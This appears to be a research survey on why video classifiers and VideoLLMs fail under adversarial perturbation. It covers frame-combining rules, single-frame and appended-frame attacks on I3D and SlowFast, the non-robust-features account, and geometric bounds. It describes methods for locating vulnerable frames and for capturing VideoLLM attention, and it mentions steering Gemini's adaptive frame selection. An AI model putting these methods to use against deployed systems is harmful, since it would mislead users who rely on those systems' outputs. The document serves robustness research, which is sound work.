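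Recent studies find that sparse sampling still makes VideoLLMs miss much of a video. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (2026) reports that they miss informative parts of long videos, and *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they miss brief events. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 questions about short events in unattacked videos. For 300 of the questions, they timed the events that determine the answer, and 87.7% of these events lasted no more than a second. The best of the 34 models they tested answered 39.6% of all the questions correctly.

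Sampling caused only some of these errors. More frames helped some models, but in a hand-checked subset, many errors remained even where the sampled frames contained enough evidence for a correct answer. Models can therefore miss the decisive frame or fail to use it even when nobody has tampered with the video.

On 1 September 2026, according to tbreak (2026), Google launched a mode in which some Gemini models select which parts of a video to inspect, instead of sampling frames at regular intervals. The model can consult the transcript, then load frames from the moments that seem relevant to the user's question, adjusting the frame rate as it goes. Google says the mode uses up to 88% fewer tokens and gives about 7% higher quality on long videos, but does not present it as a defence against attacks. An attacker could no longer work out which frames are sampled from timing alone. But the selection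 depends partly on the video's pictures and speech, which the attacker may control and might be able to use to influence which frames the model loads.

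## The explanation from how frames are combined

Once the system has sampled an altered frame, how much that frame damages the classification depends on the rule the system uses to combine frames. Under some rules, a single frame can outweigh all the others.

### An eight-frame example

For example, a 2D network might score eight frames separately, with the correct label scoring 3 logits higher than the next-highest label in each frame. This lead is the frame's margin. An attacker then alters one frame so that the other label scores higher than the correct one in that frame.

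If the system averages the logits, the label depends on the sum of the eight margins. The seven untouched frames contribute 21, so the label flips once the altered frame's margin falls below −21. Logits are unbounded, so averaging them doesn't limit how much one frame can contribute, but the perturbation budget may limit it. If small changes can push a margin no lower than −10, altering one frame leaves a total of at least 11 and the label stays correct, but altering two can bring the total to −2, which flips the label.

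If the system averages probabilities, no frame can add more than 1 to any label's total. Suppose a video has eight frames and the right label has a probability of 0.9 in every untouched frame, which is roughly what a margin of 3 over two rivals produces. If three altered frames give a rival a probability of 1, the right label still leads, with a total of 4.5 against at most 3.5. A fourth altered frame puts the rival ahead, with at least 4.0 against 3.6. Averaging protects less when the probabilities in the untouched frames are closer together. If the right label has 0.4 in each untouched frame and the rival has 0.3, one altered frame is enough to put the rival ahead, with 3.1 against 2.8.

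A third rule takes the median of the eight scores for each label, which is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth highest. Altering up to three frames has no effect, because the untouched frames all have the same scores and still supply both middle values. With four, one of the middle values comes from an altered frame, and the label flips if the altered margins are below −3. The number of altered frames needed is the same however confident the untouched frames are.

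Photographs in half of the sampled frames determined all of the labels from Google's 2017 service. Averaging logits across frames could explain this result, but it could not explain why the confidence in "Audi" stayed the same when the number of photographs was doubled.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians describe this fragility with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must corrupt to move an estimate as far as they like. For n observations, *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) gives a breakdown point of 1/n for the mean and ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n for the median, where the brackets mean rounding down. With eight frames, that is one frame for the mean and four for the median. According to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017), one-half is the highest breakdown point possible for any estimator that shifts and stretches with the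 data.

The classical definition fits classifiers poorly because an average of probabilities always stays between 0 and 1, so it cannot move arbitrarily far, but its label can still flip. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) proposes a more suitable measure, the smallest corrupted share that causes a deviation of a size fixed in advance. For a classifier, the relevant deviation is one that makes the right label lose its lead. By this measure, averaged logits in the example have a breakdown point of one-eighth if the budget allows a large enough change. Averaged probabilities have a breakdown point of one-half when the frame predictions are confident and one-eighth when they are uncertain.

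Combining frame scores by taking their median can discard the evidence that a classifier needs. If a high jump fills two of the eight frames and the other six show a run-up or a crowd, the jump barely affects the median. *Temporal Segment Networks* (2016) called the form of the combining rule an open question. The longer 2017 version, *Temporal Segment Networks for Action Recognition in Videos*, considers five rules, none of them a median: the average, the maximum, a weighted average, the average of the few highest scores, and a learned weighting. The last two are meant to emphasise the most informative parts of a video, since an action may occupy only a small part of a long recording. An attacker can exploit the same emphasis. Under the maximum rule, for example, one altered frame is enough to fool the classifier if it gives a wrong label a higher score than any frame gives the right one.

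### Networks that mix frames before scoring them

The calculation above assumes that altering a frame changes only that frame's score. This is true of a 2D network that averages frame scores, but most other designs mix information between frames before they compute any score.

In a 3D convolutional network, a filter that spans three frames spreads the effect of an altered frame to one neighbour on each side. After seven such layers, the effect can reach all eight positions, wherever it started. A median over the final features would then lack the unaffected majority it needs to limit the effect.

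A transformer computes its content-dependent weights from attention scores. If eight frames have equal scores, each has a weight of one-eighth. An alteration that raises one frame's score by 5 gives it a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 7), or about 95%. The attacker can therefore change both what a frame contributes and how much weight it gets. *VidDoS* (2026), an attack that makes VideoLLMs produce needlessly long answers, uses a concentrated pattern to capture the model's attention because sampling and pooling dilute noise spread over whole frames.

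The earliest evidence comes from recurrent networks, which process frames in order and carry a memory from one to the next. In *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) attacked such networks on 40-frame videos from UCF-101. Altering only the first frame changed the label of 59.7% of the videos, altering the first four changed 91.8%, and altering the first eight changed all of them. The alterations had to be larger when fewer frames were altered. In several examples the network also mislabelled later, unaltered frames, because its memory still carried the effect of the earlier ones.

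The researchers also replaced the recurrent part with plain averaging and altered the first 20 frames. The alterations fooled the averaging network on 87.3% of videos and two recurrent designs with long memories, LSTM and GRU, on 100%. An alteration built against the averaging network fooled the LSTM on 96.8% of videos, more often than it fooled the averaging network itself. Memory seems to make attacks easier, but averaging gave little protection once half of the frames were altered.

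### One altered frame in 32

In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) showed that convolutional networks without such memory could also be fooled by altering one frame. They attacked three networks, then among the best, using 32-frame clips from 4,000 Kinetics-400 test videos, ten for each action. The attack was white-box and untargeted, and ran the iterated gradient method for 30 steps on a single frame. For each limit on the change in brightness levels, the table gives the attack success rate in percent when the attacker picks the most vulnerable frame.

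| Network | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| SlowFast | 73 | 90 | 96 | 98 |
| ir-CSN | 60 | 79 | 91 | 97 |

If a network classified 32 frames separately and averaged their logits, and each frame had a margin of 3, the altered frame would need a margin below −93 to change the prediction. A change of two brightness levels would be unlikely to lower the margin that far so often.

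Hwang and colleagues attacked each frame position in turn and found that in I3D and SlowFast, every fourth frame was much more vulnerable than the rest. They found the same positions by adding strong random noise to one frame at a time, and 100 clips were enough, so an attacker can locate the vulnerable frames with little effort.

In I3D, two features of the first layers produce the pattern. The first filter spans five frames and moves two frames at a time, and the pooling layer after it keeps only every second result, so 32 frames become eight time steps. The filter also weights its five frames very unequally. The average sizes of its weights are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the last frame accounts for nearly 60% of the total. The filter positions that remain after pooling are centred on frames 1, 5, 9 and so on, so the heaviest weight falls two frames later, on frames 3, 7, 11 and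 so on up to 31, which are exactly the weak frames.

SlowFast's weak frames have a different cause. The network sends all 32 frames through a "fast" pathway and every fourth frame through a "slow" one as well. The eight frames that enter both are the eight weak ones, because changing one disturbs both pathways.

The third network, ir-CSN, has no such pattern. Its first layers move one frame at a time and treat all frames alike, and every frame is vulnerable. At 16 brightness levels, attacks on even the least vulnerable frame succeeded 75.4% of the time. Success rates were somewhat higher towards both ends of the clip, perhaps because the network pads the clip with zeros there, which may make an alteration stand out.

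Skipped positions and unequal weights explain which frames are weak in the other two networks, but they do not explain why altering a single frame is enough to fool ir-CSN, which treats its frames evenly. Hwang and colleagues note that ir-CSN is much deeper than the others, with 152 layers instead of 50, but they did not test whether depth is the reason.

Viewers had trouble noticing the attack. Fifteen people compared four videos with altered versions made at all four budgets for all three networks. They reported a difference less often for these pairs than for pairs of identical videos. The altered frames were easier to spot as still images, especially at the larger budgets.

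These success rates are for single clips. Many systems average several clips per video, and if the clips don't overlap, an altered frame affects only one of them. With ten clips and averaged probabilities, that clip contributes at most a tenth of the final score, so a confident label should normally stay the same. But an attacker can repeat the alteration. Hwang and colleagues also tested a pattern computed in advance, which they inserted into four of every 32 frames, spaced so that one copy always landed on a weak position. With a pattern computed from 1,000 videos, this fooled I3D and SlowFast more than 70% of the time, wherever the clip began. However, the pattern changed pixels by 32 to 64 levels, far more than the changes the viewers had judged.

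A year later, *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) reported that altering one frame fooled I3D in 99.5% to 100% of attacks. The alterations combined slight geometric distortions with added noise.

### Finding the key frames, or adding new ones

Attackers without access to the weights have to find the influential frames by trial. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) assumes an attacker who learns only the top label and its probability. The search first changes the video towards a clip of another class until the label is wrong, then restores one frame at a time. If the label stays wrong with high confidence, that frame contributed little to the attack, and the attacker can leave it unchanged. The search discards frames, starting with those that contributed least, for as long as the changes in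 the remaining frames stay below a chosen size.

With no limit on that size, the search left an average of about 2.6 of the 16 frames altered and still fooled C3D on all 30 tuning videos. The average change within the altered frames was roughly twice as large as under the strictest limit. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, the search needed about 4.5 frames. For their main untargeted tests, the researchers chose a tight limit, which spread smaller changes over 12 or 13 of the 16 frames when they did not also restrict the attack to parts of each frame. Ramesh Babu and colleagues later replaced the fixed search procedure with a learned one.

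An attacker can fool a classifier without changing the original footage. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) added two black frames with a message such as "thanks for watching" to the end of short clips and altered only those frames. In a white-box test on six networks, the untargeted attack succeeded on 95.1% to 100% of the correctly labelled videos from UCF-101. In one example, a clip was still labelled "bench press" after the plain message was added, but the altered message changed the label to "surfing".

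The added frames contain no evidence about the action, so an ideal combining rule would ignore them. But several of the six networks were inaccurate even without an attack, with accuracy on UCF-101 ranging from 34.5% to 94.9% across the six. The targeted version of the attack was also less dependable, succeeding 98.1% of the time on one network and only 27.4% on another.

### Why training allows it

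Suppose that each of the eight frames in a natural video gives the right label the same margin, z, and that a network combines the frames with weights that sum to one. The combined margin is then z, whatever the weights are. A network that uses all the frames equally has the same training loss as one that uses only the first, so training does not favor either. To fool the second network, an attacker only has to push the first frame's margin below zero.

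Real frames differ slightly, so spreading the weight across them can reduce training error. Compared with relying on one frame, weighting eight frames equally would reduce the variance of the combined error by 87.5% if the frames' errors were independent, but by only about 4% if the errors had a correlation of 0.95. *Temporal Segment Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* describes consecutive frames as highly redundant and gives this as a reason to sample few of them. Because of this redundancy, relying on one frame increases training error very little.

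Researchers have looked for such reliance mainly by withholding frames. Lei, Berg and Bansal called the problem "single frame bias" in the title of a 2022 paper. *VideoKR* (2026) gave leading models a question, the answer options and one randomly chosen frame. The models could answer more than 35% of the questions in two benchmarks, MMVU and VideoMMMU.

This figure overstates the role of the single frame, because the wording of a question often gives away the answer. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) found that leading models could answer 40% to 60% of the questions in popular video benchmarks from the text alone. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects across 78 multiple-choice benchmarks. A single frame came within five points of full-video accuracy on only 8 of them, and typically added just 3.3 points over a model given no picture.

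Their evidence on timing is stronger. On 51 benchmarks, models that received the frames in shuffled order kept a median of 96% of their usual accuracy, and models that received a continuous tenth of the video kept 78%. Guessing inflates both numbers, because a model that normally scores 60% on four-option questions would keep 42% of its score by choosing at random. Even so, the order of events had little effect on accuracy on most of these benchmarks, including 6 of the 15 whose designers claimed they test reasoning about time.

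So recent benchmarks seldom require a model to use the order of frames, but most do require more than one frame. It is unclear how far this applies to action classifiers, which receive no question and choose from a fixed list of labels. The tests also measure what a model can do with less of the video, and a model that can succeed with one frame might still use every frame it is given. The lopsided filter in I3D is more direct evidence of what a model relies on, because its weights were learned in training. A better test would be to train the same network on two collections of video, one in which a single frame is enough and one in which it isn't, and compare how often the one-frame attack succeeds.

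### When every frame is altered

No usable combining rule can stop an attacker who alters every frame so that each one favours the same wrong label. Any rule that accepts a label when all the frames agree on it will return the wrong label, and a rule that rejected such agreement would be useless on natural video, where frames normally agree. A median tolerates corruption in just under half of the frames, but a whole-clip attack corrupts all of them. The temporal median in VCR-Bench, which works on pixels rather than scores, did not help either.

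The combining rule may still affect how large the changes have to be, since Plinskiy and colleagues attribute much of the difference between classifiers to how they combine frames. But it cannot explain why a change of a few brightness levels reverses a frame's score. An image classifier has no frames to combine, yet the one that Salvatore and colleagues describe has a robust accuracy of 0%.

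## The explanation from fragile but predictive features

Changing a frame by a few brightness levels may be enough to reverse its score because the network relies on faint patterns that people do not notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed this explanation for still images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argue that photographs contain many such patterns, which help predict the labels of new images as well as training images. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network learns these patterns alongside visible features such as ears and tails. An attacker can then reverse the faint patterns without changing the ears and tails.

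If this explanation is right, a fooled network still uses evidence that works on natural images, and the attack succeeds because people judge the picture by other evidence. Training the network to be more accurate would not remove the weakness, since the faint patterns help make it accurate.

### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function φ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two possible labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

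E[y · φ(x)] ≥ ρ,

which means that it correlates with the label. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst allowed alteration:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · φ(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful non-robust feature correlates with the correct label on unmodified inputs, but its worst-case correlation is negative, which means an attacker can change the inputs so that the feature, on average, points to the wrong label.

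An invented example shows why training would pick up such features. Suppose that a classifier has two measurements, taken from separate parts of the picture:

- The brightness of the background is 20 levels above a midpoint for one label and 20 below it for the other, with a standard deviation of 20.
- A faint pattern runs through 10,000 pixel values. Its average strength is +0.5 levels for one label and −0.5 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

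Measuring either the background or the faint pattern alone gives the right label 84% of the time, and each measurement has a correlation of 0.71 with the label. If an attacker can change every value by one level, the correlation falls only to 0.67 for the background, but to −0.71 for the faint pattern.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a mathematical model of this kind, with two classes that follow bell-shaped distributions. When the measurements are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each one by the difference between its two class averages, divided by its variance. A one-level change in the faint pattern therefore counts 40 times as much as a one-level change in the background. Using both measurements raises clean accuracy from 84% to 92%, so a classifier trained for accuracy will use both. But an attack that shifts each measurement by two levels cuts that classifier's accuracy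 to 7%, while a classifier that uses only the background is still 82% accurate.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The example assumes that faint, predictive patterns exist. To find out whether real photographs contain them, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which such patterns were the only useful guide to the label. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animals into nine classes. The experiment has four steps:

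1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Alter each training image slightly so that this network gives it a chosen wrong label.
3. Relabel the image with that wrong label. To a person, the whole training set now looks mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on these images and labels, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In one version, the researchers drew the wrong labels at random. In the other, they gave each class the label of the next class on the list, so every dog in CIFAR-10 was labeled "frog". The table gives the clean accuracy of the new networks in percent.

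| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, next class's label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The CIFAR-10 column is easier to interpret because its classes are equally common, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Restricted ImageNet draws on 203 of ImageNet's categories, and 118 of them are dogs. Unless its classes are balanced, its accuracy depends mainly on recognising dogs.

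The next-class version is the stricter test because a network that learned visible shapes from it would label clean dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The new network labeled 43.7% of the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and gave only 16.2% the next class's label. It had learned more from alterations that people can hardly see than from the visible animals and vehicles. It also scored 44% on a separate test set that other researchers collected later.

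As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the alterations against an adversarially trained network, whose answers seldom change under such small alterations. Without faint patterns that strongly predicted the labels, the new network learned the shapes instead. It gave the correct label to only 5.8% of clean images and the next class's label to 65.5%.

These results rule out the idea that attacks exploit only arbitrary quirks of one network. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that a network trained on such quirks would have learned nothing useful for natural images, so it would have failed on the clean test set.

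In one of several published comments on the work, Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was just copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues accept that it copies features. But the new network would have done badly on natural images if the features it copied did not help to classify them.

A more damaging objection applies to the random-label version. An alteration that pushes a dog towards "cat" may also slightly strengthen visible cat-like features, and a new network could learn from those. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh tested this with ten provably robust features of a simple linear model. A classifier that used only these features reached 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-label set, so some of the 63.3% accuracy comes from robust features. After training on the next-class set it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing.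 The objection therefore does not undermine the 43.7% result, and Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of it.

The effect also appears in medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of medical images. The new networks reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides (11% by guessing) and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (50% by guessing). Leakage may have raised these figures too. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, networks trained on either the original or the relabelled images had at most 0.04% accuracy.

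Mouton and colleagues also found that the faint patterns are reliable only while the images stay much the same. When the tissue slides had blur, noise or other common damage, a normally trained network scored 24.89%, compared with 45.78% for an adversarially trained one. On undamaged slides the normally trained network did better, scoring 88.55% against 76.08%.

### Training on images stripped to robust features

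If non-robust features cause the weakness, removing them from the training images should make ordinary training produce a more robust network. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues recorded the outputs of an adversarially trained network's last layer before the class scores. For each training image x, they started from another image chosen at random and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same outputs as x. They gave the result x's label.

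The new image and x share the features that the robust network uses. Any other patterns come from the random starting photograph, so they have no systematic relation to the label. In a second version, the researchers started from random noise. As a control, they repeated both versions using features from an ordinarily trained network.

The table gives results, in percent, on the original CIFAR-10 test images. The budgets limit the total size of the alteration. If the alteration is spread evenly over an image, the smaller budget allows a change of about 1.2 brightness levels per value, and the larger about 2.3.

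| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, smaller budget | Robust accuracy, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, robust features, from photographs | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, robust features, from noise | 84.1 | 48.3 | 29.4 |
| Ordinary, control, from photographs | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
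| Ordinary, control, from noise | 45.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the robust images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48% at the smaller budget. Training on the control images did not, so the gain comes from the choice of features and not from rebuilding the images. Other network designs showed the same pattern. Whether ordinary training produces a fragile network therefore depends on the data.

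The data do not fully explain robustness, however. Adversarial training on the original images produced much more robust networks than training on the robust images, and creating the robust images required an adversarially trained network. Li, Wang and colleagues re-tested the method with AutoAttack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). Networks trained on robust images kept 18.9% accuracy at the larger budget, slightly below the original result, and 12.4% when the attack could change every value by up to 4 brightness levels.

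Li and colleagues conclude that both the network and the data contribute to the weakness. Engstrom and colleagues had already said they did not blame the dataset alone.

### Are these real features?

Li and colleagues mainly argue that a truly useful feature should help under more than one way of learning. They tried three methods of training a network without labels: contrastive learning, which trains it to give similar outputs for two modified copies of one image; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion, which trains it to remove added noise. They then trained a simple classifier to predict labels from the network's outputs.

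The researchers trained networks on images carrying only robust or only non-robust features, then divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among these three methods and ordinary training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They describe non-robust features as shortcuts that work for one way of learning.

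The design of the test makes a low score likely. Each non-robust image is a random photograph with a faint alteration, and the label matches the alteration. A network trained without labels learns by filling in or comparing images, and almost everything in these images comes from the photograph. Nothing in its training objective favours recording the alteration, so the classifier added afterwards receives little information about the label.

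In a further experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Li and colleagues computed alterations against a network trained by contrastive learning. Another network trained on images built from these alterations reached 60.0% accuracy with contrastive learning, but only 18.7% with ordinary training on labels. The fragile patterns a network uses therefore depend partly on how it is trained, not only on the images.

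*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions the assumption that the faint patterns are unrelated to what people see. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon propose that many of them are small parts of meaningful patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A person recognises the whole dog, while the network may respond strongly to the nose texture alone, which a small change can disguise. The paper describes such features as entangled with robust ones, to distinguish them from accidental regularities of the dataset.

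To test this, Springer and colleagues trained networks on the relabelled images, so that the networks learned mainly non-robust features. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt to carry only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should do no better than guessing.

Networks trained on the random-label set scored 21% to 23% on the CIFAR-10 images, but leakage could explain part of that. Those trained on the next-class set scored 11% to 14%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. On nine classes of animals from ImageNet, they scored 22% to 24%, twice the rate expected from guessing. Visible features push these networks towards wrong labels, so the scores probably understate the overlap. So some entanglement seems real, but the experiment does not show that most non-robust features are of this kind.

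Neither reply refutes the relabelling result, but both count against the stronger reading, in which the faint patterns are objective properties of photographs that people can't see. Both are compatible with a narrower claim: training on labels makes networks rely on patterns that help with new images from the same source, and standard attacks reverse those patterns.

How much of the weakness this explains is less certain. Springer and colleagues' next-class network reached only 21.9% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, half the original 43.7%. Engstrom and colleagues also accept that some attacks exploit faults in the network that don't correspond to any useful feature, as Nakkiran (2019) demonstrated in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*.

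### What the explanation predicts for video

An action classifier can use texture, background and motion. A swimming pool is good evidence for "swimming" even if the network detects no movement. If the explanation applies to video, the classifier will learn to use every cue that improves accuracy, and an attack will make small changes that turn the fragile cues into evidence for the wrong action.

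Some shortcuts are not fragile in this sense. A large blue area stays blue after a change of 8 brightness levels, so a network that relies on it could resist small alterations, even though it may mislabel a person standing beside a pool. The fine texture of the water is easier to disrupt. Motion may also be easier to disrupt, because it appears in the data as differences between frames. An attacker who raises a pixel by 8 levels in one frame and lowers it by 8 in the next changes the difference by 16, which could hide or imitate a slow movement.

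Video may even make faint patterns more useful. In the invented example, if a network averaged the faint pattern over eight frames, and the pattern's random variation were independent from frame to frame, the pattern alone would give the right label 99.8% of the time instead of 84%. Averaging would not make an unchanging background more predictive. But a one-level change in every frame would still reverse the faint pattern. Compression makes faint patterns less useful, since it tends to remove faint detail before the network receives the video.

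The 2018 universal attack on C3D is loosely consistent with this explanation. On UCF-101, a fixed image worked about as well as a changing pattern. But the experiment did not test whether the patterns it disturbed were predictive on natural video.

No one appears to have published either dataset experiment on video. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* suggests building a less biased video dataset, which would address a related problem. Mouton and colleagues expect similar results for three-dimensional medical scans but have not tested this.

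A video version of the relabelling experiment would be straightforward, though it would take a lot of compute. Researchers would alter each training clip so that a classifier assigns it to the next class, relabel it as that class, train a new network on the altered clips and test it on clean ones. They could run the experiment once with the same alteration in every frame and once with alterations that cancel out over the clip. Comparing the two results would indicate whether the fragile features lie mainly in appearance or in motion.

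## The explanation from high-dimensional geometry

A video classifier's input has so many values that changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the classifier's score. The geometric explanations of adversarial examples therefore start from the number of input values rather than the patterns a network learns. The simplest explanation concerns classifiers with a linear score. More ambitious ones try to prove that, with enough input values, any classifier must have errors close to most of its inputs.

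### How small changes add up

Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights w₁ to wₙ, and that an attacker may move each value by up to ε. If he moves every value in the direction that helps him, the score changes by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

If he picks the directions at random, the typical change is only

ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²) = ε‖w‖₂.

With equal weights, the aligned change is √n times as large as the random one, where n is the number of input values. A colour frame of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the ratio is about 388. For 32 such frames, it is about 2,195. Unequal weights reduce the ratio, which falls to 1 if a single value has all the weight.

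This ratio explains why computed changes do more damage than random ones, but not why they outweigh the evidence for the right label, which also adds up across input values. If every input value in a typical video is m levels from the midpoint, on the side that favors the right label, that label's lead is m‖w‖₁. The attack reduces the lead by ε‖w‖₁, so it succeeds only if ε is larger than m, regardless of the number of input values. Having more input values makes the attack easier only if the network gives weight to values that contribute little evidence in unaltered videos.

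*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) calculates how small input changes affect untrained networks, whose weights are random. Engineers usually give the starting weights of a neuron with n inputs a variance of 1/n, so that its output stays about the same size however many inputs it has. A typical weight is then about 1/√n, so changing every input by ε, each in the direction that raises the output, raises it by about ε√n. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier predicted growth in proportion to n because they ignored that the weights shrink as n grows.

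Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √n growth occurs in most common network designs before training. In their experiments on images, the growth persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training. Stronger regularization, meaning a heavier penalty on steep gradients during training, weakened the growth and eventually removed it. Continuing to train a network after its training loss stopped falling could slightly improve test accuracy but severely reduce robustness.

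Real networks are only approximately linear, but the linear predictions matched the experiments closely. The argument applies to networks as people build and train them today, and it does not establish whether a network with much smaller gradients could be just as accurate.

### When most points lie close to an error

Several theorems about that possibility use a property called concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set that fills at least half of the space.

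Random noise is a simple example. If brightness is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each possible frame is a point in a cube with 150,528 dimensions, and the distance between two frames is the square root of the summed squared differences between their values. Half of all possible frames have an average brightness below 0.5. Of the other half, 95% are within 0.57 of a frame in the first half, even though two randomly chosen frames are typically about 158 apart. The average of so many random values is almost always very close to 0.5, so a tiny change to every value is enough to move it below 0.5.

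A good classifier's errors fill far less than half of the space, but they can still be close to most points. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using artificial data whose correct labels they knew exactly. The points lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network had to tell which sphere a point came from. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

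The researchers then ran a gradient attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so the correct label could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest error the attack found was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

Their theorem limits how far away the errors can be. If a classifier labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, with p at least one-half, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about

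Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10. To double it, the classifier would have to reduce its error rate to about one in 600,000. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to this limit, so on this task they could hardly have been more robust without becoming more accurate.

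The theorem does not show that errors are unavoidable. A simpler network, whose design suited the problem, learned to separate the spheres perfectly with unlimited training data. When trained on a million examples, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along at least 325 of its 500 axes. When this network started from a perfect solution and training continued, the average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps. In this case training created the errors, and the geometry placed them close to most points.

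Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody generalised the result in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018). As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise it, the theorem applies to any classifier that makes some errors on unaltered inputs, on any data that concentrate strongly enough, such as data spread evenly over the cube. As the number of dimensions grows, the average change per value needed to turn most correctly labelled points into errors shrinks towards zero.

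### A bound that covers perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, drop the requirement that the classifier make natural errors. Their theorem concerns classes of points in the cube and has two conditions. The classifier must give the class in question no more than half of the cube, which is true of all but at most one label. The class must also have a maximum density, U, where U = 1 means that it is spread evenly over the whole cube. A random member of the class is then either misclassified already or within distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

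1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The published exponent is −2πε², which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct.)

The proof has three steps:

1. The points that the classifier does not assign to the class fill at least half of the cube.
2. By concentration, all but a fraction exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube lies within ε of those points. Only the remaining fraction is safe from attack.
3. The class can have at most U times that fraction of its members in the safe part.

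For U = 1 and ε = 2, the safe share is at most 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, or about one member in 3.6 million. A change of size 2 spread evenly over one frame is about 1.3 brightness levels per value, and over 32 frames it is about 0.23 levels. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, but the same total distance means a smaller change per value as the input grows.

The 1.3 levels are an average, and the theorem does not guarantee that every value stays near it. With VCR-Bench's limit of 8 levels per value, ε is 0.031 and the bound is about −4, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues show that some sets in the cube behave almost as badly as the formula allows, so the weak bound is not just the result of a loose proof.

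A second version of the theorem limits how many values the attacker may change. If he may change k of them by any amount, the safe share is at most 2U · exp(−k²/n). With U = 1, changing 1,500 of the 150,528 values in a frame, or about 1%, would be enough for nearly every input. This resembles the few-frame attacks on video, but the attacker in the theorem can pick values anywhere in the clip, not just in one frame.

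### Real classes are not spread out

A class with U = 1 would contain every possible frame with equal probability, and almost all of those look like static. Videos of high jumps occupy a tiny part of the cube, so their density there must be enormous. Even if a class covered half of the range of each of the n values, its volume would be 2⁻ⁿ and U would be at least 2ⁿ. The bound would then guarantee nothing for changes averaging less than about 120 brightness levels, nearly half of the full range.

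Shafahi and colleagues raise this objection themselves and illustrate it with handwritten digits. They enlarge each picture by replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels, which adds dimensions without adding information. A classifier for the small pictures can handle the large ones by averaging each block, so the best achievable robustness, measured per pixel, stays the same. In the formula, U rises just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

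Ordinarily trained networks nevertheless became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Adversarially trained networks tolerated about the same change per pixel at every size, as the theory predicts for the best possible classifier. Shafahi and colleagues therefore attribute the extra weakness to the training process. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 values and the same number of classes, ten. Networks were far easier to fool on the photographs, even after adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety within each class of photographs, which spreads the class over more of the cube.

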